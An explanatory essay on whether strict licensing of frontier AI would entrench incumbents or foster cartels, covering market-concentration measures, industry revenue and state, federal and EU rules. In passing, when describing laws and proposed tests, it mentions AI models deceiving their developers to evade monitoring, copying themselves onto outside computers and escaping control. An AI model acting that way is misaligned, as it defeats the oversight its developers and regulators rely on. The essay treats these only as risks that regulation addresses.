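# Heavy regulation of frontier AI and the risk of market concentration and cartels

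## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Governments license or test many products that can do serious harm, such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Since 2023, lawmakers have debated whether to treat the most capable AI systems the same way. One objection is economic and does not depend on how dangerous the systems are. On this argument, strict rules would cost so much to meet that only today's leading companies could comply. With new developers kept out, those few companies would keep the market, stop competing hard and begin to act as a cartel. The public would get higher prices and slower progress, and a few private companies would control digital systems that everyone else depends on.

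A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023, when it was OpenAI's newest, but it no longer is. Because the frontier shifts, laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them, which the developer can count before anyone has tested what the model can do. The companies that train such models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most AI companies instead build products on a frontier model that they pay to use, or adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A rule could therefore leave thousands of AI startups alone and still keep new companies from training frontier models.

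"Heavy" regulation here means that a developer needs permission to train or release a model, or faces binding limits on doing so. A duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident is much lighter, and the objection applies less strongly to it.

### Five premises

Taken apart, the claim has five steps.

1. The rule raises the cost or the risk of entering the market.
2. The rise falls harder on newcomers than on incumbents.
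3. Fewer firms survive than would have survived without the rule.
4. The survivors restrain competition among themselves.
5. The public loses more from all this than it gains in safety.

Premise 1 is easy to accept for a licence, since applying takes money and time and the agency may refuse. But a licence could instead lower risk. An investor may prefer a known set of tests to the chance that a legislature bans the product after they have invested, and a hospital or bank may be more willing to buy from an unknown company if it holds a licence.

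The argument depends more on premise 2. Whether a compliance bill is ruinous or tolerable for a newcomer can depend on the statute's coverage threshold, the level of revenue below which the rule does not apply. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.2 percent of it on compliance, and a company with revenue of $40 million spends half. If the threshold is set at $500 million, the small company pays nothing, and the smallest company that has to comply spends 4 percent of its revenue.

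Premise 3 requires comparing the market under a rule with the same market without it, which nobody can observe. If training costs leave room for only four frontier developers whatever the law requires, a licence may burden newcomers badly without changing how many survive, because those newcomers would have failed anyway. The number of developers may also stay at four for years after a law takes effect, even though a fifth would have entered without it. Counting firms before and after the law would not show its effect in either case.

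The fourth step introduces the word "cartel", and it does not follow from the first three, because a few firms may still compete fiercely. Each uncertain premise also lowers the probability that the whole argument holds. If each of the first four premises has an 80 percent probability, given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is about 41 percent.

Premise 5, unlike the others, weighs one good against another. A person can accept the whole causal story and still want the rule because they think avoiding a catastrophe justifies a less competitive industry. Someone who rejects premise 4 and expects no cartel can still oppose the rule on the narrower ground of concentration, because three developers in honest competition seem worse to them than eight.

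### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is 3,000. Squaring gives larger firms more weight, so the leading firm in this example has 40 percent of sales but accounts for more than half of the index. The HHI is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms.

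The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800, a threshold set in their December 2023 merger guidelines. A market with five equal firms (2,000) is above the threshold, and one with six (1,667) is below it. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed a merger between competitors illegal if it left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. The 2023 guidelines lowered those figures to 1,800 and 100 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). If the firms with 20 and 10 percent in the example merged, the index would rise by 400 to 3,400, enough to trigger the presumption under either version.

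The 2023 guidelines came from the Biden administration and have outlasted it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman under President Trump, told the agency's staff in February 2025 that the guidelines would remain in effect until the agencies adopted a revision. He wrote in *Merger Guidelines* (2025) that stability mattered more than a rewrite with each administration. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a practice guide for lawyers, still described the guidelines in July 2026 as shaping the agencies' reviews. They do not bind judges, though. Some lower courts have read the underlying statute, the Clayton Act, as concerned mainly with economic welfare, and the Congressional Research Service left open whether courts would give market structure the independent weight that the agencies do.

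The index can measure concentration for the claim about AI rules, but the presumption doesn't apply, because it covers mergers and a licensing law that keeps a challenger out involves no merger. In the earlier example of a market at 3,000, a fifth firm might have entered if there were no licence requirement and taken 10 points of share from the leader. The shares would then have been 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10, and the index 2,400. With the requirement, the index stays at 3,000, so a chart would show no change even though the rule has made the market 600 points more concentrated than it would have been. The index also depends on how the market is defined. A company may hold 40 percent of the sales of frontier models but a very small part of all software sales, and no formula determines which figure matters.

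A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that keeps new firms out even though incumbents earn more than a normal return, which is what their investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. High profits ordinarily attract competitors, so if profits stay high and no one enters, something must be keeping competitors out. If incumbents are losing money, no barrier is needed to explain the absence of new firms. A lack of licence applicants would therefore not, by itself, show that the licence requirement was keeping firms out.

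### Large firms, concentrated markets, collusion and cartels

People arguing about technology companies often treat four different things as one. A carmaker that sells 5 million cars a year is very large, but it holds only about 6 percent of a world market of 80 million cars. If sixteen such firms divided that market equally, the HHI would be 625. Buyers could switch from any one of them to another, so its size would give it little power over the price.

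A market can be concentrated without collusion. Suppose two makers of power-station turbines each have half the market, for an HHI of 5,000. They compete by sealed bid for big orders that come once every few years. Neither firm sees the other's offer in time to respond, and losing an order would hurt more than any later reprisal, so both bid low and the power companies benefit.

Tacit collusion means that competitors avoid competing hard, without any agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate. For example, two petrol stations across the road from each other might each earn $1,000 a day at a high price. If one cut its price and the other didn't react, the first would earn $1,600 a day. But the other owner can see the new price and match it within an hour, after which each station would earn $500 a day. An hour of extra earnings isn't worth that loss, so neither owner cuts the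 price, even if the two have never spoken.

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, for instance over price, output or the pace of improvement. The pace of improvement matters for AI because developers compete largely by releasing better models. The agreement matters legally because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, as Chambers summarises it, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The owners of the petrol stations have made no agreement, so they generally fall outside that prohibition, even though drivers pay much the same as they would under a cartel.

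An industry also doesn't have to go through the four in order. Forty taxi firms that each have 2.5 percent of a city's trade (HHI 250) become a cartel as soon as they agree to fix the fare. That cartel would be unstable, because with forty members, one will soon offer a discount. Concentration makes collusion easier to start and to police, so premise 3 supports premise 4 without proving it.

### The licensing dispute of 2023

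The AI version of the claim took its present shape after a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new government agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the scheme to the licensing of nuclear power plants, and Altman agreed that the tools should need a license. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency and preferred rules on particular uses of AI.

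The main objection is already in the transcript, partly in Altman's own words. Asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman named a burden that a company like OpenAI could handle "but a smaller one couldn't", and said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who also supported licensing, warned of regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered to serve an industry rather than the public. He worried that the rules would be so heavy that only the big players could follow them. Altman proposed a threshold below which startups, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. He said a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to write into law, but one based on a list of dangerous capabilities would be more accurate.

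That remedy answers part of the objection, because a threshold protects startups that stay small. A startup that means to overtake OpenAI must eventually cross the threshold, probably while it is still losing money. It then faces the full licensing regime with far less to spend than the companies it is chasing. How much this matters depends on the cost of a licence relative to the cost of training, and no one at the hearing gave figures for either.

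Senator Cory Booker raised concentration directly. According to the U.S. Senate record, Altman replied that many people would build models but only "a relatively small number of providers" could work at the leading edge. Altman thought this had benefits as well as dangers, since a government would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus feared an oligarchy of companies able to shape what people believe. Altman had proposed the licensing rule, but he expected a concentrated frontier with or without it. If he was right, premise 3 is somewhat weaker.

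A reply from outside came within weeks, when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay in June that borrowed an old theory about Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban the sale of alcohol for moral reasons, bootleggers wanted the ban because they sold alcohol illegally, and together they got laws that neither group could have won alone. Andreessen wrote that the people sincerely worried about AI are the Baptists, and that the bootleggers usually win, getting "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). In July, Fortune (2023) reported that he had said on a podcast that big companies want "a government-protected cartel". He went on to describe a regulatory barrier that obliges anyone in the business to employ "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". This explanation describes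 a barrier to entry, which premises 1 to 3 cover, but gives no reason to think that the companies behind the barrier would agree on anything.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail or backfire by concentrating power in ways that could not last. He proposed openness instead. His worry is political. It concerns who holds a powerful technology, so it would stand even if the few licensed companies competed hard on price rather than forming a cartel.

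The economist Bruce Yandle, who devised the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, later supplied part of the mechanism missing from premise 4. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, he pointed to regulatory "sandboxes", schemes in which companies try out new products together with regulators. Companies that meet regularly in this way learn what their rivals are developing, and Yandle expected "cartel-like behavior" to blunt the incentive to invent. This is a sensible route from regulation to collusion, but he offered it as a prediction and cited no case in AI. He also thought that major new developments would then come from firms and countries outside the arrangement. That is the start of a counterargument, because a cartel has trouble holding back progress when it has able rivals it can't control.

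The critics had interests of their own. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in startups and cites the danger of entrenched incumbents as the reason for its political programme. Yann LeCun also accused advocates of regulation of seeking capture when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving its models away. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues list both among the corporate voices whose accusations of capture seem self-serving, and the same list includes the testimony of Altman, Marcus and Montgomery. Most of the policy experts in their 17 interviews, held in early 2024, were more worried that companies would get weak rules or none. An interested party can still be right, and the truth of the five premises doesn't depend on who puts them forward.

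In 2023 the cartel was an inference about what licensed companies might do later. By September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was openly asking that rivals be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports the FTC chairman's reply that companies wanting both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

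## How concentrated frontier AI is already, and why

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of the revenue from frontier models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue in August 2026 at an annual rate of $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. American law required no licence to train or release a model during those months, so licensing cannot explain their lead. Testing premise 3, that a rule leaves fewer firms, requires knowing how many firms the market supports without the rule.

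### Market shares and the index

The research group Epoch AI compiled revenue for eight developers as of September 2026. The journalist 张 gives the annual rates in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* as $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. Anthropic has 56 percent of the $116 billion total and OpenAI has 34.5 percent. The squares of those shares are about 3,140 and 1,190, and the six Chinese companies add only 20. The HHI, which is the sum of the squared shares, is therefore about 4,350, more than twice the level at which the American agencies call a market highly concentrated.

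Errors in the small figures hardly affect the index. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that puts DeepSeek at half a billion dollars instead of one billion, and using that estimate moves the index by less than 40 points. A bigger problem is that the list leaves out Google, Meta and xAI. Google does appear in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business use of AI by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The report covers what businesses spend on APIs, which let their software send work to a model. Anthropic has 55 percent of that spending, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent, for an HHI of just under 4,100. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent, and the index was below 2,920 however the remaining 12 percent was divided, so it rose by more than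 1,100 points in one year.

How broadly the market is defined changes the result more than any of these errors. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts revenue from all generative AI at nearly $200 billion a year. In a market that wide, the eight developers contribute only about 1,460 points, so the market is not highly concentrated if all the other sellers are small. One more seller the size of OpenAI would add 400 points and bring the total back above the threshold for high concentration.

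Open-weight models also complicate the count, because anyone can host one and charge for it. According to 张, Epoch AI estimated that only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. If DeepSeek earns $1 billion, customers spend roughly $12.5 billion on its models. Counting all of that as DeepSeek's revenue lowers the index for the eight developers to about 3,700.

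| Market | HHI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI alone, by revenue | 5,280 |
| Those two and six Chinese developers, by revenue | 4,350 |
| The same eight, with all spending on DeepSeek's models credited to DeepSeek | 3,700 |
| Business spending on APIs (Menlo Ventures) | 4,070 to 4,090 |
| All generative AI, if every other seller is small | 1,460 |

Competition authorities usually settle such questions by asking whether enough customers would switch if the price rose by, say, 5 percent. A company that uses a model to sort customer emails could probably switch to an open-weight model, but one that needs the strongest available coding agent might have only two or three possible suppliers. For that kind of work, the higher figures are more accurate.

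Usage is less concentrated than revenue. Menlo Ventures estimates that open-source models account for 19 percent of usage, up from 11 percent a year earlier, but only 4 percent of spending. Spending is also a rough guide to how much computing power a company has. The analyst You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that the scale of China's AI construction is 15 to 20 percent of American investment.

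The market leader has been overtaken despite a high concentration index. Anthropic began 2025 with annual revenue of $1 billion. By the end of July 2026 it had reached $65 billion and passed OpenAI, which had tripled its own revenue in a year. But Anthropic was already a frontier developer when it began to catch up, so its rise is better evidence of rivalry among incumbents than of how easily new firms can enter.

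### Why so few companies

A developer pays a high fixed cost to build a model and can then copy it almost for free. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) identifies this combination as a source of increasing returns to scale. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and $100 a year to serve each customer. A developer with 10 million customers has an average cost of $300 per customer, while one with 100 million has an average cost of $120. The larger developer can charge $150 and make a profit, but the smaller one would lose $150 on every customer at that price.

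Serving customers is expensive too, since every answer uses chips and electricity. Rhodium Group estimates that gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, is about 65 percent at Anthropic, 45 percent at DeepSeek, 26 percent at Zhipu and 18 percent at MiniMax, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Developers have to fund their next model from that margin or from investors' money. According to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), MiniMax spent two and a half times its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026, a level of spending that makes a developer dependent on its investors regardless of regulation.

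Chips and cloud services strengthen the advantage of size. A newcomer without data centres rents computing power from a cloud company, and several cloud companies, including Google and Alibaba, also develop models. A cloud company can accept a thin profit on a model that brings customers to its data centres, while a company that sells only a model has to earn its whole return from it. 张 reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 45 percent in a year, to $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

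Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) add scarce training data and competition for talent to the causes of concentration in *Beyond Monoliths*. Several of them work for Martian, which promotes routing work among many specialised models, so they have a stake in the argument against large ones. Still, it is easy to see how competition for talent could contribute. People who have managed a very large training run know which methods failed, and companies seldom publish that information. A rival that hires them gets some of that knowledge, so their movement between companies also helps newcomers.

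User data is a weak explanation for the concentration. Users reveal a model's mistakes, which helps its developer correct them, and a better model attracts more users. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue even though ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, by the figure 张 cites, so the number of users does not by itself determine which company leads. A smaller number of programmers giving a model long, checkable tasks may produce more useful data than far more people asking it casual questions.

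The leaders also have better access to capital, but challengers can still raise money. Five large American technology companies raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, against $90 billion in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网. Four challengers, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, together raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, about twenty times what they raised in all of 2025. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone spends about as much on computing in eight months.

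### The natural-monopoly argument

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the standard example, since a second network under the same street would double the cost of digging without bringing anyone more water. *Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, examines the pressures towards concentration in AI. In 2024, the research organisation RAND studied whether foundation models met the conditions for a natural monopoly.

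Suppose developing a model has a fixed cost *F* and serving each unit of demand costs *c*. One firm can meet total demand *q* for *F* + *cq*. Two firms that each develop a model and share the customers spend 2*F* + *cq*, so the second firm adds *F* to the industry's costs without increasing output. This holds at any market size, provided the two models are equally good for every purpose and *c* doesn't rise with volume.

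Neither condition is certain to hold. Customers may want different things from a model, in which case a second model is worth something to them and the extra *F* isn't wasted. A developer that buys a large part of the world's chips may also have to pay more for each additional chip, so *c* rises as the developer grows. A market can support several firms even when one would be cheaper, as long as their margins cover the duplicated cost.

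The number of frontier developers the market can support depends on their fixed costs relative to its size. Suppose the market is worth $100 billion a year, developers keep 60 percent of revenue after serving costs, and staying at the frontier costs each of them $14 billion a year. Four equal firms would each have $15 billion to cover that fixed cost, but five would each have only $12 billion and lose money. If the market doubled and the fixed cost stayed at $14 billion, it could support eight firms. But if developers responded to the larger market by each spending $28 billion a year on better models, it could still support only four.

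Frontier AI looks more like the last case. Menlo Ventures reports that business spending on AI deployment grew from $8.5 billion in 2024, when RAND did its study, to $177 billion by September 2026. The frontier developers' share of that spending rose from 50 to 69 percent in the final year alone. A twentyfold increase in the market should have made room for many new frontier developers if the cost of keeping up had stayed the same. Instead, the leading companies spent the extra revenue, along with investors' money, on competition that had become more expensive. This is good evidence that the market tends strongly towards a few firms, though not towards a single one, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown very quickly.

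### Open-weight models, prices and algorithms

The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the frontier by some months. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their evidence also suggests that the leading companies' customers have alternatives.

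According to a Rhodium Group comparison reported by 虎嗅网, most leading Chinese models complete a standard task for between $0.04 and $0.50, while the strongest Claude models cost $2 to $4. Many businesses still pay the higher price, which suggests that a lead of a few months is worth a great deal to them. Older abilities get cheaper very fast. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, cites an Andreessen Horowitz estimate that the price of a million tokens (the word fragments in which developers bill for text) at the level of GPT-3 fell from $60 in 2021 to $0.06 in 2024. Power in this market therefore comes from having the newest model, since a monopoly on last year's would soon be worth very little.

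Open weights make hosting competitive, but they also take revenue from the company that trained the model. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. A day later twelve other companies were hosting it there. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them charging less than Zhipu. 张 reports that Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent in those twenty days, although total use of the model grew by 17 percent. Customers gained, but Zhipu has less to spend on a successor.

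Developers of open-weight models have begun looking for ways to earn money from the companies that host them. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July under a licence that requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate commercial agreement. According to 张, Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of the large American cloud providers' K3-related revenue. It isn't clear that copyright law protects model weights, so the licence may be hard to enforce. If such arrangements fail, competition from open-weight models will depend on funding from investors, or from parent companies that profit from the models in other ways.

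Better algorithms could help newcomers more than cheaper chips do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Outside estimates had usually been too high. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, the 10<sup>26</sup> figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

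If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Many well-funded startups could raise that. It is only about 1.4 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter, so the final training run can't be the main cost of staying at the frontier. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers and running the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

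Whether newcomers can use those algorithms depends on how the algorithms spread and how large a training run they need. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but it makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A startup that learned the technique would gain far less from it than OpenAI would. Kaplan's disclosure therefore lowers the estimated price of a frontier training run by more than it lowers the price of becoming a frontier developer.

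### What a rule could add to the baseline

Concentration supports premise 3 only to the extent that it exceeds what these causes would produce anyway, and that baseline is changing. Suppose the index for business spending on APIs rises by 300 points in the first year of a licensing law. It rose by more than 1,100 points in the year to autumn 2026 without such a law, so the law might have had no effect, or even slowed the trend.

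In the earlier example of a market with room for four firms, each firm had a margin of $15 billion and a fixed cost of $14 billion. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would leave all four in business. Only a rule that cost each of them more than $1 billion a year, perhaps by delaying releases, would reduce the number to three. A newcomer with little revenue would struggle with compliance costs much sooner, but it would also need the $14 billion. Restricting open-weight models could harm competition more than the compliance costs would, even if all four firms survived, because those models limit what the four can charge for work that doesn't need the newest model.

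## What heavy regulation of frontier models would require

If a rule cost a frontier developer more than $1 billion a year, the cost would probably come from delay. Publishing a safety plan takes staff time, but the developer can keep training and selling models in the meantime. If it needs a permit, however, it may have to hold back a finished model while its rivals improve theirs. The table therefore ranks the possible rules mainly by what each one stops a developer from doing until it complies.

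| Rule | What the developer must do | What it may not do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and incident reporting | Publish safety plans and report accidents | No restriction |
| Registration | File its name, owners and contacts | Operate before filing |
| Outside audit | Hire an independent auditor each year | No restriction |
| Approval before release | Submit each finished model for testing | Release the model |
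| Licence to train | Satisfy an agency before training starts | Train the model |
| Cap or moratorium | Keep all training below a limit | Train above the limit at all |

### Publication and incident reporting

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. According to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

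Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, giving the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

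A large developer must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must happen in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft. The company must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

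None of this makes the company wait for official approval, since it can publish the report on the day it releases the model. The law does require a large developer to follow its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework, and the fewer commitments it makes, the fewer it can be fined for breaking. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to publish its release report would owe no civil penalty under that clause.

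Under the revenue test, a startup could raise $10 billion, train a frontier model and still stay outside the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. But if a large company controlled the startup, the parent's revenue would count toward the threshold.

The compute test leaves out some very capable models, including, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026. SB 53 requires no release report for a model below the compute threshold, however capable it is. The legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, and from 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them.

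New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. New York's law originally also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in computing, but the final version follows California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois chose the same deadline and fines.

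The New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 26 companies that were hosting Zhipu's model in September would have no obligations under it merely for hosting the model.

### Registration

One sentence in the New York law resembles a licence requirement. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lasts two years and lists the company's names, addresses and contact people and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5 percent or more. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains the same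 prohibition from the same date, but developers must renew the statement every year.

Neither law requires a developer to pass a safety test before filing. Any developer that files the form and pays the fees can operate, so the laws require registration rather than permission. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. Over a full year, the daily penalty comes to $365,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest company that has to register.

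Registration could still become the basis for heavier regulation. Once a statute forbids operating without a filing, a later legislature need only add conditions for accepting the filing. New York's regulator can already issue rules under the act and may consider further reporting requirements, but the act gives it no power to license models.

### Outside audits

Illinois went further than the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out its yearly independent audit as a significant step. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the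 developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit can face the same fines of $1 million and then $3 million.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it, and a bad report would not by itself take a model off the market.

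California also considered requiring audits. A version of SB 53 described in a California State Assembly analysis would have started them in 2030, to give a young audit industry time to grow, but the enacted law left them out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. If this is right, Illinois has in effect set a national audit requirement.

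The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Because the commitments are voluntary, they carry no coverage threshold or statutory fine. A newcomer that hasn't signed the accord has no obligations under it, although its customers may come to expect the same commitments.

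### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act goes beyond an audit but does not require approval before release. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test. At the earlier estimate of roughly $140 million in chip rental for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, one of 10<sup>25</sup> costs about $14 million, so a small company can enter the strictest category before it has any customers.

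The provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Recital 112*). It can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not present one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable or influential as those above it.

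Providers of general-purpose models must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, even if the model poses no systemic risk. Open-source developers are exempt from both kinds of documentation. To qualify, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so it helps developers of small open models but not developers of open-weight models near the frontier.

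Providers of models that pose systemic risk have further duties. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists model evaluation, including adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave), along with risk reduction and incident reporting. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists adequate cybersecurity. The provider can release the model without waiting for an official to agree with its assessment.

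Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market where this is necessary and appropriate. Commission staff may first open talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any safety commitments the provider offers binding. *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores a request.

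The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it exceeds 3 percent for any company with turnover below €500 million. A market leader with €65 billion in turnover could owe €1.95 billion, far more than California's $1 million. A startup with €20 million in turnover could owe €15 million, or three-quarters of its turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to pay the maximum for a minor breach.

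### Testing and approval before release

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Anthropic had supported transparency laws, but Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now clear enough to go beyond them. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

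Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private companies do the testing, and wants safeguards against political favouritism. The main sanction would be losing the right to release the model, which would hurt a frontier developer far more than a $1 million fine. He wrote that governments might later need stricter measures if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

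The burden of such a rule depends heavily on how long the tests take. If a model is six months ahead of the best open-weight alternative and testing lasts 90 days, its developer would lose half of that lead before earning anything from the model. Rivals covered by the rule would wait too, so the leaders might keep their order while developers below the threshold caught up. The delay could help some challengers, unless they had to pass the same tests before overtaking anyone.

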